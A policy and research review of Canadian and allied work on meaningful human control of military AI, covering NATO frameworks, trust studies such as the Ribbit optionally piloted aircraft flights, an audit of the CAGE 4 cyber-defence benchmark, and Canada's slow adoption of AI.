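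*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* has a checklist of five facets that fits the case well: awareness, weaponeering, context control, predictability and accountability. Awareness begins with a thorough understanding of the weapon, so the commander would need to know how the classifier behaves in poor light. Weaponeering means choosing a weapon and its settings for a particular target. Controlling the context, for example by clearing the tunnel first, makes the robot's behaviour easier to predict. Without predictability, it is hard to hold a commander accountable for the result. The facets depend on one another, and a unit that skipped awareness could not make up for it with a careful report afterwards.

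The tunnel example also shows a problem with sharing control among many people. After a wrongful death, the tester can blame the commander, who can blame the intelligence officer. Looking at the whole system explains the failure better than looking for one culprit, but it gives everyone a reason to think somebody else was responsible. The remedy is to assign each decision to a named person before the mission and give that person the authority to refuse.

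### Which NATO principles become more precise

The task group's report relates human control to NATO's six Principles of Responsible Use, and the analysis adds the most to two of them. The principle of responsibility and accountability doesn't specify which human answers for the outcome, but a project can use the "by whom" dimension to list the people involved and their decisions. Governability includes the ability to switch a system off. Operators lose that ability in the tunnel when the radio signal drops, so a project has to specify what the machine does when nobody can reach it.

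The work also helps somewhat with explainability. Designers who consider what an operator must understand in order to intervene can test an explanation by whether it helps the operator intervene in time. The work helps less with reliability, since knowing who controls a classifier doesn't show how often it is wrong. It makes little difference to lawfulness or bias mitigation.

The analysis also raises a problem for Canada's requirement of a human in the loop for lethal force, because the operator with two seconds per target would meet that requirement as worded. The Authority Pathway, with its two separate requests for permission, does better. But it also depends on prior control, because someone must write its stored rules and keep them current.

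### What the record shows about DRDC

There is better evidence that DRDC's scientists work on these questions than that they took part in these groups. HFM-330's report includes a membership list that can be checked for Canadians. Press coverage doesn't name members from any country, and Canada's membership of NATO isn't evidence that it sent anyone. The NASA work for HFM-247 is American, and neither NASA's tenets nor HFM-330's bowtie model should count as a DRDC contribution.

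ICHMS's *IDEaS Schedule* (2024), a programme from a conference on human-machine systems, lists Lieutenant Commander Joseph Geeseman of the US Navy as co-chair of NATO's Human-Autonomy Teaming Specialist Committee. Geoffrey Ho of DRDC's Toronto centre chaired a panel on space operations at the same event, and David Dunwoody, Ho's co-author on the IMPACTS model, gave a talk. Their appearance on the same programme as Geeseman doesn't mean that either Canadian defence researcher belongs to his committee.

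The schedule doesn't show the committee's parent body. The STO doesn't usually have standing specialist committees, so this one probably belongs to another part of NATO. If the committee writes standards, its guidance is a different kind of document from an STO research report, but the schedule doesn't show whether it does.

Ming Hou of DRDC is the Canadian whose work comes closest to this field. A speaker biography from the IEEE Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society (IEEE SMC, 2024) says his book on intelligent adaptive systems helped produce international standards and UN white papers. This claim of influence does not establish that he sat on the NATO committee or helped write its guidance.

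*Interaction-Centred Design for Engineering A Resilient Human-AI Symbiotic Partnership* (Hou, 2025), a slide presentation to the Canadian Academy of Engineering, lists eight problems in teaming people with AI, including machines that perform badly in uncertain conditions or with too little data, bias in both people and AI, mental overload, and unsettled accountability. Hou also argues that human-centred design is insufficient for complex, safety-critical systems and can even be harmful. He wants designers to start from the interaction between person and machine.

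HFM-330, by contrast, recommends a human-centred process that involves the various stakeholders from an early stage. The disagreement is probably smaller than the labels suggest. Hou objects to designs that fit a machine to its user but neglect the rest of the system, and HFM-330 makes much the same objection when it refuses to treat control as a simple attribute. The two would differ in practice if a project had to choose whether to first consult the people who will use and answer for the machine or the engineers who model how users and machines exchange information.

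Hou illustrates his argument with US Airways Flight 1549, which lost engine power two minutes after leaving New York in January 2009. The captain had to go from supervising the automation, "on the loop", to making the decisions himself, "in the loop". He had a little over 100 seconds to decide, and all 155 people on board survived. The flight is a good example of a person rescuing a system from a situation its designers hadn't planned for, but the circumstances were very favourable. The pilot was experienced, the emergency was obvious and there was only one aircraft to manage, whereas an operator with 17 vehicles may not notice that one of them needs intervention.

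### The dispute over vagueness and speed

Critics of meaningful human control doubt that engineers can build to a phrase that people interpret differently, and some evidence supports them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves complained that policymakers and designers had no detailed theory of it. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* acknowledges a "plethora" of seemingly divergent versions and proposes another framework to try to align them. Dutch researchers interviewed twelve experts from military, engineering, philosophical and human-factors backgrounds and found both variation and consensus in how the experts understood the term.

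The defenders reply that general principles are normally vague. "Safe" is also vague until somebody specifies how much load a particular bridge must carry. On this view, a project should work out what human control requires for each system and setting, and do so again when either changes. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper that builds on HFM-330, takes this view. It argues that the right kind of human involvement depends on its purpose, which may be to improve performance, to keep a system safe or lawful, or to meet a government's ethical commitments. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), from the University of Southern Denmark, takes a similar approach in its toolkit of best practices for policymakers, developers and users.

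This reply is more convincing about design than about compliance. The five facets, four properties and 17 methods give a conscientious team plenty to work with, but they also let a careless team choose among standards. The list of properties doesn't set a minimum for each, so an inspector has no number to check against, as there would be for a bridge.

Measuring the degree of human control could narrow the gap. TNO's *Meaningful human control in defence applications* reports a laboratory test that does this. TNO is the Dutch research institute where van Diggelen works, so the group that most firmly maintains that control is measurable also built the test. That is usual for a new method and no reason to dismiss it. But laboratory results are weak evidence of how much control tired people have under fire, and other institutes would need to get similar scores with the same test.

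Speed is a harder problem, because a force that waits for human approval may lose to an opponent whose machines fire without it. Commanders will then be tempted to drop the approval step or approve by reflex. The best answer from defenders of human control is that people can decide before a mission where a machine may operate, for how long and against what, so these decisions take no time during the fight. *Bounded Autonomy* (Schraagen, 2024) supports this answer by arguing that systems only ever have autonomy within bounds. People set those bounds and can tighten them.

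Control through limits set in advance depends mainly on whether the people who set them can predict what the machine will meet. It works well for a robot that clears mines from an empty field, but badly in a tunnel that civilians entered an hour after the commander signed the order. Some tasks move too fast for a person to approve actions in real time. Humans can still control the machine in advance, but they must rely more on testing and forecasting, where the evidence tends to be weakest for systems built on deep learning. A commander who can neither predict the machine's behaviour nor intervene should not send it armed. Hertie School's *Human-centred control of AI is both possible and necessary* (2026) presents a more confident position, that of the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, in a chapter for a NATO book series. But "necessary" is a claim about what governments owe people, and it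 would hold even if control turned out to be technically very difficult.

HFM-377, held in Amsterdam in 2024, examined the problem in information warfare, where there may be no single moment comparable to pulling a trigger. Software might sort thousands of messages, and people may act on its selection without knowing what it left out. Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, observe that research on trust developed around reliable machines doing well-defined tasks under a human supervisor. More capable and interactive systems fit that arrangement less well. *Team Metrics* (2024), a symposium paper on several people controlling several drones, calls for measures of coordination and readiness across the whole team, since assessing each operator separately could miss failures between them.

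The NATO Science and Technology Organization's summary of the symposium warns against letting human factors become "the first victim of speed (again)". It calls for more research on how people and AI interact, for funding and frameworks that bring industry, government and researchers together, and for robust metrics of meaningful human control. The call for metrics is a concession to the critics, because it implies that the existing ones are not good enough.

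## Measuring trust and testing AI since 2021

In 2023, five years after the Autonomous Warrior trials, TTCP returned to HMAS Creswell on Jervis Bay for its AI Strategic Challenge. Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group (DSTG) hosted more than 150 defence scientists from the five countries, who ran live experiments and demonstrations. According to DSTG's *AI technology rises to the challenge* (2024), the director of experimentation, Chris Shanahan, wanted to put AI "under stress" in realistic missions to find its strengths and weaknesses.

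There were five streams of experiments. DSTG names four subjects: recognizing objects with equipment carried in the field, sharing resources between units, helping soldiers on foot understand their surroundings, and adversarial AI, meaning attempts to fool or corrupt an AI system. Members of the Australian navy, army and air force also took part, so future users saw the technology early.

A trial that looks for weaknesses is a good source of assurance for anyone who can read the results, but TTCP appears to have published no results. DSTG's account omits error rates and the names of the systems that failed. DRDC's role is also unclear, because DSTG lists Canadians among the participants but credits no system or experiment to DRDC. It singles out British and American research as useful to the Australians.

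DRDC's role is clearer in two other field tests. In February and March 2024, it tested two AI-enabled tools for sensing and surveillance at Project Convergence, a multinational experiment in California (DRDC, 2024). In September 2025, its Valcartier centre ran the Men Against Machines trial for an STO research group, SCI-359. A Canadian brigade hid soldiers and vehicles with camouflage and decoys, and drones carrying commercially available AI tried to find and classify them. DRDC (2026) reported more than 120 participants from ten NATO countries and described the trial as NATO's first direct test of camouflage against AI in a realistic field setting.

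DRDC wants the data mainly to improve camouflage. A buyer could also use it to judge a commercial detector's reliability, by seeing how often the detector misses a vehicle under a net. But DRDC's account of the trial does not include the detection rates.

### The agreement between DRDC, Dstl and DARPA

In September 2024 the Canadian, British and American defence departments announced an agreement to research AI, cyber security, resilient systems and the "information domain" together. DRDC leads for Canada, Dstl for Britain, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, for the United States. DARPA (2024) called it the agency's first trilateral project. The partners want to avoid duplicating work, to make AI that stays trustworthy when skilled opponents attack it, and to certify software faster. The British announcement, *UK, US and Canada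 to collaborate on cybersecurity and AI research*, also lists human-AI teaming, including medical triage.

The agreement is separate from TTCP, and Australia and New Zealand are not parties to it. In *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025), Dudman and Bull, of the British company Riskaware, describe TTCP's cyber-defence challenges as running alongside the research that led to the agreement.

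The announcement named one project, CASTLE, which was already under way. DARPA's *Cyber Agents for Security Testing and Learning Environments* describes a toolkit that creates realistic computer networks and trains AI agents to help defend them against long-running intrusions. DARPA plans to make datasets from it public. By early 2025, according to Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025), Dstl had a project agreement with DARPA, and BAE Systems was working with CASTLE teams to test defensive agents on networks and against attackers they had not encountered in training. That work is British and American. Jaspinder Komal, the head of DRDC, said in 2024 that the announced agreement would "potentially enable a multitude of cooperative research projects", but no published result with an identifiable Canadian share has appeared since.

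### What a cyber-defence score measures

TTCP's CAGE challenges are public, so outsiders can check them. In the fourth, released in 2024, five AI agents defend parts of a simulated network, and the team loses points when an intruder disrupts the network users' work. No published account links CAGE to the Jervis Bay experiments or identifies a specific Canadian contribution.

Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, reran the two defenders that other researchers use for comparison. They found that the simulator ignores any order sent to an agent that is still busy with its last one, without giving an error message. If the ignored order was to restore a computer from a clean copy, the team still loses a point, a penalty missing from the published reward tables. One defender, H-MARL, normally avoids the problem by checking whether an agent is busy. When the researchers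 turned this check off, H-MARL's score fell by 146 points from about minus 131, although its agents carried out the same actions and the network was no less safe.

Chance also had a large effect on scores. Two runs of the same defender on the same 100 scenarios could differ by almost 15 points, and fewer than five points separated the top two entries on the challenge's leaderboard. An official could not reliably choose the better of those two entries by score.

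Dudman and Bull had already noticed in 2025 that orders were being ignored, and had changed their set-up to work around the problem. Both teams could find the fault because TTCP had released the code, but nobody outside the five governments can check the Jervis Bay results for similar faults.

### Trust aboard an optionally piloted aircraft

In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied human trust in an autonomous system during flights of a small aircraft that could fly itself. Five of the seven authors work for Ribbit, the Toronto company that developed the system. The others are Ming Hou of DRDC and David Dunwoody of the Royal Canadian Air Force, who had earlier worked together on the IMPACTS trust model. The paper lists no allied partner, so this is a Canadian study and not a NATO or TTCP product.

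The aircraft was a two-seat Challenger 2 that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. A safety pilot on board or a remote pilot on the ground could take control at any time. The test team collected about 200 hours of data between 2021 and 2023, in summer and winter, and in crosswinds up to the strongest the aircraft had been shown to handle.

The flights were meant to develop and demonstrate the technology, and the trust study came later. Two test pilots and three test engineers reviewed cockpit video and instrument readings from their own flights. They estimated how much they had trusted the system at each moment, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (absolutely), and how much trust they had needed to let it continue. Wang and colleagues call this second quantity the trust threshold, and a person takes over when it exceeds their trust.

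The threshold was very low during taxiing, when the aircraft was slow and a mistake would probably do little harm. It rose during takeoff as speed, vibration and workload increased, and the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengaged the autopilot. A sudden nose-down movement just after lift-off reduced trust even when it was safe. In cruise the system held its course more precisely than the test pilots and gave a smoother ride, and trust slowly grew. The threshold rose fastest and highest during landing, then dropped once the aircraft had left the runway.

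Pilots sometimes took over during taxiing because they were impatient with how gently the system accelerated and braked, so a researcher who counted every takeover as a sign of distrust would have misread them. In other tests, the aircraft had to make rapid, roller-coaster-like movements so that engineers could measure its stability. Pilots accepted larger movements when they were flying than when the system was, although they knew it had finer control, so they probably trusted it too little in these tests.

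The researchers applied three models to the data:

- The performance-process-purpose model explains trust by what a machine does, how it works and what it is for.
- The dispositional-situational-learned model separates a person's general readiness to trust from the circumstances of the moment and from experience.
- IMPACTS-H, an extension of Hou's earlier model, treats trust as a changing quantity and relates people's behaviour to its distance from the threshold.

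Wang and colleagues found the models helpful for interpreting what had happened but insufficient for detailed numerical predictions.

Five people are too few to establish how pilots in general behave, and these five reconstructed feelings from recordings, some probably years old. They also used takeovers and body language as clues when they drew their trust curves, so the curves can't independently confirm that people take over when trust falls below the threshold. The analysis covers normal flights, so it gives little idea of how trust recovers after a serious failure. Because Ribbit's published figures include no failure rate, readers cannot compare the crew's trust with the system's reliability.

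The study is a good source of ideas for experiments. Researchers could have many pilots fly the same landing with automation of varying quality, and ask them at the time how much they trust it. Wang and colleagues propose controlled tests of this kind, with repeatable manoeuvres.

### Canada's call for real-time trust calibration

In 2026 Canada's defence department offered money for research on the same problem through *Cognition and trust*, part of Innovation for Defence Excellence and Security (IDEaS), a programme that DRDC manages. The research is meant to produce systems that measure an operator's trust during a mission, adjust it to suit the machine's reliability, and repair it after a failure. A Canadian university must lead each team, and the team must have members from at least three organizations. A team can receive up to $1 million until March 2028, and IDEaS expects to spend $4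 million in all. Every project must include some testing, but software simulation is enough.

The call supports the modernization of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile threats to North America. IDEaS wants the tools that manage trust to be fully independent of the autonomous systems they are used with, to protect Canada's sovereignty by avoiding dependence on a supplier. Independence also has a scientific advantage, because a manufacturer that builds the tool for measuring trust in its own drone has a reason to prefer high scores.

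Applications closed on 17 June 2026. The call lists no winners, and IDEaS reserved the right to fund none of the proposals. IDEaS had funded six networks at almost $1.5 million each under an earlier call, the Department of National Defence's *Autonomous Systems for Defence and Security*. The networks' subjects ranged from medical advice systems to cyberattacks on groups of uncrewed vehicles.

A real-time calibrator requires estimates of how much the operator trusts the machine and how trustworthy the machine is at that moment. Researchers can estimate the operator's trust using questionnaires, behaviour or physiological sensors. Estimates of the machine's trustworthiness depend on testing. If engineers tested a surveillance drone in southern Ontario in July and the air force flies it over the Arctic in January, the calibrator may guide its operator toward a level of trust that was appropriate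 for the Ontario conditions.

### Trust without assurance, and assurance without trust

Users' trust in a system can differ greatly from the evidence that it works, as a hypothetical case shows. An infantry company and an engineer squadron each have software that looks for roadside bombs in drone video. The infantry have used theirs for a month on roads with no bombs. It has never missed one, and they trust it completely, but nobody has tested it.

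The engineers' software has passed a thorough test, finding 95 of every 100 bombs and giving a false alarm for 2 of every 100 harmless objects. Suppose one object in a thousand on their road is a bomb. The software will then raise about 20 false alarms for each real one, and within a week the engineers are ignoring it. Any single alarm is probably false, but ignoring it is still a mistake, because checking takes minutes and a missed bomb can kill them.

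The infantry need a test and should trust their software less until they have one. The engineers need to know the false-alarm rate in advance and have a quick way to check each alarm; another test would not help them.

Testers can also go wrong by measuring only the machine. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, point out that a system with 95 percent reliability may do worse in practice than one with 90 percent if its users struggle to correct its mistakes. In an invented example, each system makes 1,000 decisions. The 95 percent system makes 50 errors. Its operators correct 10 of them but overrule 20 good decisions, leaving 60 errors. The 90 percent system makes 100 errors, but a clearer display lets its operators correct 70, and they overrule only 10 good decisions, leaving 40 errors.

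Helmer and colleagues prepared their paper for a session at an international summit on responsible military AI in Seoul. They work for institutions in the United States, Britain, Australia and Singapore, and none of them is Canadian. They mention neither NATO nor TTCP, and Dstl's participation doesn't make the paper a product of either network. Their main practical warning, which still applies to allied research, is that testers may need a huge number of runs to evaluate an AI system but can usually recruit only tens of people to use it. They know of no validated simulation of human users that would make up the shortfall.

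### Which NATO principles the studies test

This research bears mainly on two of NATO's six principles, reliability and governability. The camouflage trial and the Jervis Bay experiments should have produced good evidence on reliability, but the organizers have not published the figures. CAGE's figures are public, but the audit found that they measure less than their users thought. The Ribbit flights offer some evidence on governability, because pilots could take control from the machine and did. However, they were trained test pilots monitoring only one light aircraft.

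Explainability is largely untested. None of these studies compared crews who received explanations from their machine with crews who didn't, though the 2026 call lists explainable autonomy as a possible topic. The call also encourages researchers to make their methods work for diverse populations, which is the closest any of this work comes to bias mitigation. There are no tests of lawfulness or responsibility, although DSTG reports a strong focus on law and ethics at Jervis Bay.

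### Does designing for trust invite over-reliance?

Some critics think trust is the wrong goal. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a paper from the British think tank RUSI, mentions the view that the word is misplaced because machines have no motives. It also cites Joanna Bryson, who argues that no one should trust AI, since engineers can build it so that people remain accountable for what it does.

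The practical danger for designers is over-reliance. A clear display, a confident explanation and a steady flow of messages can all make a machine seem more dependable without making it so. The critics can find some support in the earlier Canadian call for research "aimed at developing and fostering trust" and at increasing the uptake of autonomous systems. Those aims rest on the assumption that people trust these systems too little.

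Researchers reply that they want calibrated trust. Balis and O'Neill write of an "appropriate level of trust", and the 2026 call warns against both misuse and underuse. That is the right aim, but stating it doesn't show how a particular design affects its users' trust. Researchers could test this by secretly giving some crews a degraded version of the machine. Trust should fall. If it stays high, the design is encouraging trust without helping crews judge how well the machine works. Neither the published evaluation of the Authority Pathway nor the Ribbit study included such a test.

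The objection will probably remain partly valid even if the measurements improve, because the people who fund trust research also want to field the systems. The 2026 call presents calibrated trust and "accelerated capability adoption" as reinforcing each other. They often will, but calibration should slow adoption when a machine is worse than its users believe.

### From research to use

Canada's more familiar problem has been getting AI into service. In *When the Teeth Eat the Tail* (2023), Robert Engen, a military historian who had taught at the Canadian Forces College, reviewed the country's progress and found plenty of research but few systems in use. He blamed organization and culture more than technology, because commands kept separate data and computer systems and the career system rewarded operational postings over technical skill.

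Slow procurement made this worse. A technology purchase above $10 million was likely to take about ten years, so most AI projects stayed small enough to avoid the full process. The department's AI strategy had been complete since mid-2022 but was still unsigned. Engen described DRDC as one of several pockets of expertise in an institution that was badly placed to use their work.

One of Engen's examples is from 2021, when the Canadian government urgently needed the names of Afghans who had worked for its forces and had to be evacuated. The names were in paper files, so a team scanned the files over a weekend and used an AI tool to extract thousands of names. The department later presented this as a success for AI, but Engen saw a failure of basic record-keeping that the tool had partly made up for.

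The department released its AI strategy in 2024, according to Salt's *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Defence* (2025). DRDC's budget has since grown almost sevenfold, and the government has committed $4.3 billion over 20 years to science and technology for NORAD modernization, including work on autonomy and human-machine teaming. The Canadian Army took an AI-powered cyber-defence system to a NATO event in Istanbul in October 2025, according to Breault's *AI and Digital Defence* (2026).

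There is less evidence of change in what the forces use every day. The first example in Defence Stories' *The future is now at DRDC* (2026) is Shadow Maker, a tool that helps staff black out sensitive passages in documents requested by the public. The article presents its other examples, such as trauma care and vessel tracking, as projects. Funding for prototypes has improved, and Canadian Defence Review advertised two IDEaS challenges in 2026 worth up to $6.75 million each, one of them on reliable AI for combining sensor data. Even these awards are below the $10 million threshold where, according to Engen, the long delays begin. The public examples so far fit his forecast that Canada would keep producing minor tactical tools and that large-scale adoption was very unlikely this decade.
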